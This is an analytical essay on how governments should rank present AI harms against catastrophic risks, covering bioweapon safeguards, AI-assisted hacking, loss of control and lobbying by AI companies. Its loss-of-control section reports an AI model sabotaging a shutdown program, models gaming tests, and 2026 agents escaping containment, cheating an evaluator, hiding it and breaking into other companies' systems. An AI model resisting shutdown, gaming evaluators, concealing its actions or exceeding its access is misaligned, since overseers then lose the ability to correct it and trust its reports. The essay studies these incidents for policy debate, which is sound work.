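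AI companies had to decide on safeguards before either study appeared. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's own small trials had shown that the model gave novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but could not rule this out. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it added safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking. Google DeepMind took extra measures for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after one of its early-warning tests raised an alert. The safeguards were mostly filters that block questions and answers about weapons.

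These decisions show that the companies' tests could no longer establish that the models were safe, which does not prove that the models were dangerous. Better tests are hard to design, according to Bengio and colleagues, because laws and treaties forbid much of the relevant work, leaving researchers to use harmless substitutes, and because governments classify much of what they know. The filters are also imperfect. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

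The evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from AI is narrower than the term implies. Most of the public research is about biology, with some on chemistry. Bengio and colleagues have a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones. Critics have a stronger case when they call the claim about AI and nuclear weapons speculative than when they say the same about viruses.

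### Cyberattacks

Harm has already been recorded in cybersecurity. The attacks that Bengio and colleagues list include one in which an extortion gang destroyed data with a program that a language model had probably written.

In November 2025, Anthropic published one of the most detailed accounts of a state using AI for hacking. It reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of important decisions. Claude also produced false results during the campaign, such as passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for others to check the account.

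AI's overall contribution to cybercrime is as uncertain as its contribution to fraud. In one recent comparison, the amount of data stolen by ten major families of ransomware, the software that extortion gangs use, rose by 93%. In another, attacks on industrial companies rose by 87%. Bengio and colleagues think AI's part in such increases has been limited and probably secondary to other causes. So far it has mostly made familiar attacks faster or more numerous. But they add that some attackers would probably not have acted at all without AI, which would make all the harm from those attacks part of AI's marginal risk.

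AI shows more hacking ability in tests than in crime figures. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so a high score does not necessarily favour attackers. But criminals can be less careful than a hospital, which has to be sure that a security tool will not break its systems. This difference weakens the 2024 assumption that defenders would keep the advantage. Even so, Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about the missing comparison for Anthropic's Mythos model is still fair.

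The newest evidence came from accidents at AI companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other companies' systems from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). By early September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had evaded containment. The targets were real organisations with their own defences, so the agents showed these capabilities outside tests. If agents can break into a company when nobody has asked them to, someone could probably get them to do it deliberately, though that person might not have the computing power of a leading AI laboratory.

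A cyber catastrophe would be something much worse, such as a national power cut lasting weeks. That such a catastrophe could happen is still an inference, but a modest one, because attackers have done serious damage without AI. In 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Nobody knows whether AI will let many more people carry out attacks on that scale or larger before defenders catch up.

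### Loss of control

Until 2026, almost all the evidence on loss of control came from experiments. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported that in 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a program meant to shut it down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control. They also found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests, so tests might miss dangerous abilities. In July 2026, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions.

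By then the most important incident had already begun. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on them, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The damage seems to have been modest. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-written entry in its database of AI incidents, records that no customer data was stolen and that both companies strengthened their safeguards.

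The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. The brief calls the breach one of the clearest real-world warnings of a possible route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

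The panel's immediate conclusion was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better safeguards would help only until agents learned to plan around them.

The panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it neither predicted such an outcome nor took the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. People stopped these agents, but that does not show they could stop more capable ones. The panel made no recommendations and instead reviewed methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

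Whether the breach counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The breach comes close to meeting that definition because the agents got past constraints. It does not meet the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues gave in February, which requires that there be no clear way of regaining control. Because the definitions differ, the two assessments' conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The assessments are not entirely independent, since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, although each draws on the work of many other experts.

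### Misalignment or misconduct

Present-harms critics did not dispute that the breach had happened, but Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system did what its makers had set it up to do. In their view, it had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. They took the breach as evidence of an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight, and said the panel had turned it into a technical mystery by choosing this case and describing it as a problem of agents.

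Catastrophic-risk researchers could accept most of that description, though they would call it reward hacking. The same event can involve both a careless company and a badly aimed goal in the system. If any capable system will take such shortcuts when its makers are careless, then careless companies with more capable systems are a danger, whatever the behavior is called.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point about how the panel interpreted the agents' written output. The panel said it used words such as "goal" and "try" only as shorthand for observable behaviour. But elsewhere it wrote that agents had willingly risked losing their reward for the benefit of the group, which the agents called a "sacrifice". The text a model produces while it works is not a reliable record of why it acts, so the evidence of what the agents did is much better than the evidence of what they knew or wanted.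 Techdirt similarly objects to the word "rogue", which suggests a rebellious mind where there may be none.

The critics also argue that a company's misconduct is reason enough to hold it liable, without relying on disputed claims about catastrophe. They are right about this breach, because Hugging Face is an identifiable victim and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. But the argument does not help a government predict what the next generation of agents will do, and the panel noted that some losses might be too large for a single company to cover.

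### What is still speculative

As of early December 2026, nobody has documented a mass-casualty event in any of the three catastrophe domains. The US strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls involved an AI-enabled targeting system, but it was a conventional attack ordered by people, and AI's role in the error is disputed.

The lack of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a disaster had been one in five every year since the Bletchley summit, there would still have been about a 50% chance of three years without one. The record rules out only the most extreme warnings about the recent past, and it is little evidence of how risky systems that did not exist until this year are.

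Several things that critics could call science fiction in 2023 have now happened. AI agents have got past their operators' restrictions and broken into other companies without being told to. State-linked hackers have used a chatbot to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Novices using AI have outperformed experts on some biology problems. These dangers are the same whether a language model has a mind and real goals or only behaves as if it does.

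The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on many steps. An AI system would need abilities far beyond those shown in the Hugging Face breach, a way to keep itself running while people tried to stop it, and a means of killing everyone or permanently taking away their power. Any of these steps could fail, and nobody has good data on how likely each one is. The UN panel found that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is therefore a personal judgement, as is the view that the chance is negligible.

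The critics' third claim was that the evidence for catastrophe is weaker than the evidence for present harms. This still holds for biological weapons and permanent loss of control, since there is no recorded disaster of either kind involving AI, while Grok has produced millions of sexual deepfakes. It holds less clearly for cyberattacks. AI's contribution to hacking is at least as well documented as its contribution to fraud, so officials who take one seriously on the present evidence have little reason to dismiss the other.

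### AI as normal technology

Some researchers think AI will change society profoundly without escaping human control. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so needs neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is trivial, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

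Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI's largest effects will probably take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations adopt them. Factories had to rearrange their work before electric motors did them much good, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow for similar reasons. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and think that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They still describe a future with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they say they do not know what will come after it.

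The argument is stronger for the economy than for the catastrophe domains. An insurance company may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it appears. The Hugging Face breach happened during a developer's own training and tests, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they consider the median outcome and do not try to attach probabilities to their predictions. Someone can agree with them about the median and still worry about an unlikely disaster.

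They do address disasters, however. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in itself and to rely mainly on *resilience*, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, in which case the likelier dangers would be familiar ones such as inequality. They share some ground here with the present-harms critics, although they reach it by a different route.

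Kapoor had co-led the 2024 paper that found so little evidence of marginal risk, and Narayanan was a co-author. Their emphasis on resilience fits that paper's method. Once researchers trace a threat from a chatbot's answer to a victim, they find many places to stop it besides the chatbot. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, hospitals can practise working without computers, and public health agencies can test waste water for new diseases. These measures are useful whether an attacker relies on AI, a textbook or a colleague, so governments can justify them without first settling how much AI adds to the risk.

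Resilience is a less convincing answer to loss of control, because a sufficiently capable agent, unlike a virus, might study the defences against it. The UN panel asked whether safeguards designed today would still work once agents could understand them and plan around them. Defences may have to change as quickly as the systems do, and the slow institutional change that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to moderate AI's effects could then become a weakness.

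## How to weigh frequent harms against rare disasters

A government needs more than better evidence to decide which dangers to put first. Ministers could agree that scammers use chatbots every day and that an AI-assisted pandemic is unlikely but possible, yet still disagree about where to spend the next million pounds. The priority claim is that the money should go first to harms that are certain and fall on people with little power. Catastrophic-risk researchers have a well-developed argument for putting rare disasters near the top of the list.

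### The argument from expected harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has defended this argument in essays since 2023. It has four premises:

1. How much a risk matters depends on its *expected harm*, which is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do.
2. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible.
3. Some catastrophes cannot be reversed.
4. Protection against them has to be in place before they happen.

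Multiplying probability by loss, as insurers do, can rank a rare event above a common one if the rare event is bad enough. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls this a "repugnant harm calculation". He accepts that uncertainty should reduce the weight given to a risk, and gives this as one reason he cares about the harm AI does now. But he thinks the possible loss of the human species is too large to leave out.

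The essay breaks the probability of catastrophe into four questions. Will people know within ten years how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (A)? If so, will somebody order it to do something catastrophic (B), or make it autonomous with dangerous goals of its own (C)? And will existing defences hold (D)? If governments do nothing new, the chance of catastrophe is roughly:

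P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming that neither makes the other more likely. Someone who answers 50%, 20%, 20% and 90% gets a 1.8% chance of catastrophe, while someone who answers 10%, 2%, 2% and 99% gets about 0.004%. The results differ by a factor of about 450, though neither set of answers is absurd.

A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answered the charge that the argument is a form of Pascal's wager, which says that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. He relied on a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. He argued that 5% is not minute and that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable, but conceded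 that such surveys are not enough on their own to drive policy.

If some catastrophes are irreversible, they might deserve more weight than their expected harm suggests. Most safety rules come from accidents. Investigators find out why an aeroplane crashed, regulators change the rules, and later passengers are safer. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) warns that people could permanently lose control of autonomous AI systems, after which human intervention would no longer work. Nobody could then learn from the mistake as regulators learn from a crash.

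Present harms can be irreversible too. A Dutch parent who spent years in debt because of a wrongful fraud investigation cannot get those years back. But a society that ruins some of its members can still stop, compensate them and change the law. Precautions against disaster can also be hard to undo. Bengio accepts that fear of extinction might help an authoritarian government justify constant surveillance, and says people must work hard to prevent this.

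Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". That is easier to believe about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is fairly cheap, than about halting AI development, which might delay new medicines. Their proposal partly addresses this with strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that a false alarm would do less harm.

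Even so, Bengio does not treat present harms as secondary. Critics asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would take all the public's attention. He replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of victims of child labour, and that we should still prepare for rising seas even though climate change already causes droughts. He and his co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including work to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer while budgets can grow, but it does not help an official who must choose between two good proposals with a fixed sum.

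Bengio's later statements depend less on multiplying probability by severity. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* uses the same figure as a threshold for urgent precautions. A government can use such a threshold to decide when to act, but not how much to spend, because a 2% risk and a 50% risk both exceed it. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) begins with that year's break-ins by AI agents. Those incidents are stronger evidence than a survey, but they don't establish the probability of a disaster.

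### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that faulty hospital software kills 500 patients every year, and that an AI-assisted disaster would kill 10 million people. If the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year, twenty times that of the software. If the chance is 1 in a million, its expected harm is 10 deaths a year, one-fiftieth that of the software. The expected harms are equal when the chance is 1 in 20,000.

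Governments will not learn from experience which probability is right. If the annual chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000, a century without one would still be about 90% likely, so a government that had prepared well would probably look as if it had wasted its money.

Ranking risks is also different from ranking actions. Suppose the government could save 250 lives a year by spending a sum of money to fix half of the software errors. The table shows how many expected deaths the same sum would prevent if it were spent on the disaster instead. That number depends on the percentage by which the spending reduces the chance of disaster.

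| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths a year | Prevented by a 1% reduction | Prevented by a 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

At 1 in 1,000, the disaster is by far the larger risk. But if the money could reduce the chance of disaster by only 1%, spending it on fixing the software saves more lives. If it could reduce that chance by 10%, preventing the disaster is the better choice. Correctly identifying the largest risk in an official assessment is therefore not enough to decide where to spend money. Likewise, critics who show that a disaster is unlikely have not shown that every precaution against it is poor value.

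The first million may also achieve much more than the tenth, so a sensible budget would probably include some work on both. Real decisions are harder than this example, which counts only deaths. Officials must also decide how bad a schoolgirl's humiliation over a fake nude is, or a job refused because of age, compared with a small chance of a pandemic.

### Invented probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, dispute the second premise. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with records of similar events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement. Insurers use records of past car accidents, and astronomers combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI extinction has no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so only personal judgement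 is left, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

These judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median trained forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the trained forecasters gave figures too close to zero to be visible on a chart. The participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

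Track records can't show which forecasters to trust about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The rival hugely overstates the risk of rare disasters. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

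Even on the lower forecasts, extinction is a larger risk than most present harms when risks are measured by expected deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, or roughly 400,000 a year until 2100. Critics who dispute this conclusion have to reject the method, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

The first atomic bomb test in 1945, which Bengio mentions in his 2023 essay, is a hard case for the present-harms critics. Physicists wondered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier cases to count, but it would have been reckless to ignore the question for that reason. They did the calculations and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. AI researchers have no theory as good as the one the physicists used. So the case is a reason to investigate a danger before anyone can estimate its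 probability, and perhaps to delay an irreversible step, but it is not a reason to believe any particular estimate.

This is close to Bengio's distinction between "unlikely" and "uncertain". He thinks that when a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, the right response is to find out more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible, but these might be too weak if the risk is large. They think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a forecast about something without precedent.

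Their argument about legitimacy does not have this problem. They say that a government must be able to justify its policies to the people those policies burden, especially when the burden is uneven. For example, a ban on publishing powerful open models would hurt the small companies and researchers who use them, and a number that nobody can explain would be a poor justification for that harm.

### What justice adds

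Expected harm treats the loss of a pound the same whoever loses it. Critics object that people with savings and lawyers can recover from losses that ruin others, which is part of what Kamala Harris meant by asking whose life a harm threatens. Officials can partly answer this objection by giving more weight to harm to people with little power. If each of the 500 hospital patients in the example counted three times, the software would be the larger risk until the yearly chance of disaster passed about 1 in 6,700, instead of 1 in 20,000. This threefold change matters, but it is small compared with the disagreement about probability.

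Disasters can also harm poor people most. In the first months of Covid-19, death rates in the most deprived areas of England were more than double those in the least deprived. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably follow the same pattern, because care workers and bus drivers cannot work from home, and poor countries tend to wait longest for vaccines. Concern for people with little power is a reason, then, to prepare for pandemics as well as to regulate benefits software.

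A critic could answer that rich people have their own reasons to prevent a pandemic, because it would kill some of them too, while few of them will ever have software score their benefit claims. On this view, officials should concentrate on harms that nobody powerful has a reason to stop. The argument has some merit, but self-interest did not lead governments to prepare well for Covid-19.

A different reply is that some duties do not depend on what does the most good overall. People have claims against those who wrong them, and benefits to others do not cancel those claims. The Dutch government, for example, owed money to the parents it had wrongly accused. It would have been wrong to keep that money for pandemic research, even if the research would have saved more lives.

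This argument is persuasive when the government itself does the wrong. It is less helpful with fraud and deepfakes, where other people do the harm and the government's duty is to protect the victims, because the government has the same kind of duty to protect the public from a terrorist with a virus. Most people would also accept that a duty can be set aside when enough is at stake. For example, few would insist on paying compensation on time if paying it a month late would stop a pandemic.

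Catastrophic-risk researchers can appeal to justice too. A company that exposes everyone to a 1% chance of death without their consent arguably wrongs them even if nobody dies. In a related argument, Bengio includes people's future well-being and their ability to control their own future among the human rights that need defending.

Critics can also argue that preventing known wrongs needs no forecast. When Grok was publicly posting images that digitally undressed women, nobody had to estimate a probability to know that X should stop it. Choosing a remedy usually requires some forecasting, though, even when the wrong is known. Scrapping the Dutch model would have ended its discrimination by nationality, but officials could not have known how many families that would save from ruin. Still, they can count the affected families a year later and correct their mistakes, which they can't do with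 a forecast of extinction.

The claim that present harms should come before catastrophes is therefore strongest for wrongs that a government is itself committing, which it should stop whatever other dangers it faces. The claim is also fairly strong for harms with cheap remedies whose effects officials can check. It is much weaker as a general rule, because the people it is meant to protect would be among the most likely victims of many catastrophes.

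### When small harms add up

Present harms might also contribute to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation. A *decisive* catastrophe is a sudden event that wipes people out or permanently ruins their prospects, usually in scenarios where a superintelligent system pursues the wrong goal. An *accumulative* catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

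The idea comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A fault in one place can spread along the connections and grow, as when one power station fails and its load overwhelms the next. Damage can also build up with little visible effect until the system reaches a threshold and changes suddenly. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

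Her example, set in 2040, describes a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made reliable information hard to recognise, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust one another or their governments cannot organise a recovery. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

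If this is right, the usual contrast between small present harms and large future ones is misleading. A deepfake harms its victim and may also make the public slightly less able to cope with an emergency, so preventing it has two benefits. But the argument adds much weight to only some present harms. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and it is hard to see how a biased program at one employer would bring down civilisation. Critics who rely on accumulative risk could end up giving serious wrongs a lower priority because those wrongs threaten only their victims.

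The hypothesis also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. A critic who dismisses forecasts of AI takeover as invented cannot consistently accept a forecast of collapse from accumulated harms. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think her hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, which is a modest claim given how limited the evidence for both is.

She answers two objections herself. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid-19 does show that shocks can spread fast, but most countries' economies recovered within a few years, so it is also evidence of resilience.

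The other objection is that the model is too complicated to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it would lead governments to look for early warning signs in many areas. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. But she leaves how to recognise the threshold for collapse to future research, and until that is known, officials could not tell whether a society was close to collapse or in temporary trouble.

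Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kasirzadeh's scenario leaves out people's reactions. Each problem in it makes the others worse, while almost nobody organises effective opposition. Real societies have strikes, elections and protests, which can slow or reverse a trend. The recent bans on "nudification" apps fit this objection well. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, so she has not ignored resistance completely. Jedlička still expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

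Some related arguments do not depend on a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worry that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. Institutions might keep working but stop serving human interests. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the more modest argument that harm from repeated, everyday use of AI deserves sustained attention because it is harder to notice and attribute than a single disaster. This is easier to defend because it gives officials a reason to study gradual harms without proof that those harms could end civilisation.

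### Setting priorities without probabilities

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of the most capable AI systems, avoids numerical probabilities. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference itself. Contributors included foreign experts and people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, all of which develop AI. The report says it does not represent the position of any institution or country.

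It divides risks into five areas and describes the evidence and severity of each in words:

| Area | Severity, in summary |
|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Substantial actual harm, rising rapidly |
| False or misleading information | Substantial actual harm, spreading further |
| Failures in critical systems | Increasing harm, potentially significant |
| Effects on society and thinking | Limited current harm, building up over time |
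| Catastrophic and existential risks | Some actual harm emerging, potentially severe |

The report identifies the first three areas as the most pressing at present, so its ranking of current harms is closer to the critics' than to one that puts extinction first. But discrimination has no area of its own. Equality of opportunity comes under effects on society, where the report describes current harm as limited. That area also includes jobs, and the report cites a Bank of Korea study which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 in four years, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The study could not isolate AI's contribution, so the report may describe the harm as limited partly because nobody has established the cause.

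The report's evidence on incidents has a similar bias. It draws on an OECD database of media reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake of a politician than about an applicant rejected by software. The database recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, but the report warns that this increase does not measure growth in actual harm. The report also excludes military AI, one of the more obvious ways AI could contribute to mass death.

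The report sets priorities according to how urgent a situation is and how serious its consequences could be. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. A disaster that has never happened can therefore be urgent if there would be no time to stop it once it began. These criteria account for irreversibility and the need for early prevention without estimating a probability.

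The writers recommend a different response to each combination. Urgent harms with local effects, such as a wave of similar scams, need quick action to contain them. Widespread harms that build up slowly need long-term monitoring. Harms that would be urgent, widespread and irreversible need tests and safeguards before companies release a system. Routine management is enough for the rest.

This is more useful than a single list, because the officials who freeze a scammer's account are seldom the ones who test a new model. It also explains much of the disagreement, since fraud can need the fastest response even though work on catastrophe has to start earliest. The writers acknowledge that resources are limited and trade-offs unavoidable, but they set no numerical thresholds and do not say how to choose when two kinds of response need the same money. A finance minister who can afford either a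 fraud unit or a team of model testers would still have to judge how much harm each would prevent.

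## Who decides which risks come first

If no calculation can rank the risks, someone has to use judgment, and the ranking may depend on who that is. The power claim is that the current ranking serves the people and companies that helped shape it. Critics make at least three separate charges: that AI companies promote distant dangers to escape rules on the products they already sell, that funders and researchers with shared beliefs gained unusual access to governments, and that the people AI affects most were absent when officials set priorities.

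Lobbying records are evidence about the companies' aims. Grants and job placements are evidence about the funders' access, and guest lists are evidence about who was missing. A critic could easily be right about who was missing but wrong about the companies' aims.

### What companies lobby for

Amba Kak (2023), executive director of the AI Now Institute, told ministers and company executives at the Bletchley summit that a handful of firms were tightening their hold on the economy (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, which few companies control, so a summit that treats ever larger models as inevitable helps those companies. Kak also asked why a developer bound only by voluntary promises would make changes to a product that hurt its profits, and said governments should not give a "clean chit" to systems already in use.

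This explains how companies could benefit from the official agenda, whether or not they planned it, but it doesn't show that they talk about catastrophe in order to benefit. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* notes that the summit's schedule used the phrase "frontier AI", which echoes the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies set up to police themselves. That is weak evidence, since officials often borrow an industry's vocabulary. Better evidence comes from Time magazine, which reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union the year before to keep general-purpose systems like its own from being classed as inherently high-risk. OpenAI did want lighter rules on its current products, but it lobbied for them before the extinction warnings of spring 2023, so it did not need the warnings as cover.

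OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 counts against the claim that AI companies want governments to concentrate on catastrophe and are trying to avoid subjects like bias and deepfakes. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass harm. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor to oppose it, arguing that such dangers were a matter for the federal government. It suggested that states could deal with issues like bias in hiring and deepfakes.

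Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) lists venture capital firms, start-ups, open-source groups and Fei-Fei Li among the other opponents. But Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill, and Anthropic eventually judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

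A critic could reply that OpenAI was being shrewd in its letter. Congress had passed no such law, so asking for federal rules meant, in effect, asking for no rules, and a supportive sentence about hiring bias committed the company to nothing. That is a fair reading of this letter, but it fits less well with a later one, in which OpenAI supported the main provisions of SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of AI. Those provisions include independent audits and a duty to work out users' ages, and they apply to products on sale now. The simplest explanation is that companies resist duties they find burdensome and accept ones they find manageable, whichever danger the duties concern.

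Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries usually play down the risks of their products, but this is only partly convincing. An AI company that warns that its next model could kill everyone also implies that the model will be extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors, whereas a tobacco firm would gain nothing from such a warning about its cigarettes. Still, when California tried to turn the AI companies' warnings into legal duties, most of the large companies behaved as other industries do.

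Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she grew wary of the whole risk-based approach when she saw how readily companies signed up to it, and that regulation should start from people's rights. Her objection would apply even to an official list that ranked a present harm such as fraud first.

Governments, like companies, had something to protect. Amnesty International UK pointed out that Rishi Sunak had promoted using AI to catch benefit fraudsters only a week before the summit. A government that uses such software has its own reasons to prefer a discussion about superintelligence, even without lobbying.

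### Funders, fellows and shared beliefs

The best evidence about the network of funders comes from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy sent it through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

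Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Think tanks received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since 2019.

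Open Philanthropy also had ties to AI companies. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and promised to give away any profit. Anthropic's president was married to Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy.

Horizon replied that it neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk nor pursued particular policies. Politico found a 2022 document saying that the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though the same document said it valued ideological diversity. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, called the influence covert, which is a little strong because Horizon listed its fellows on its website. But a voter who looked up a senator's staff would have had trouble finding out who paid them and why.

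All this shows that the network had access, but it is much harder to say what the access achieved. Senators' offices told Politico that members made their own decisions, but they would have said so whether or not it was true. Blumenthal's plan to license developers of advanced AI, which people in the network favoured, did not become law, while Congress did pass the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes. Politico thought the network had more influence in Britain, where researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated the government's work on advanced AI.

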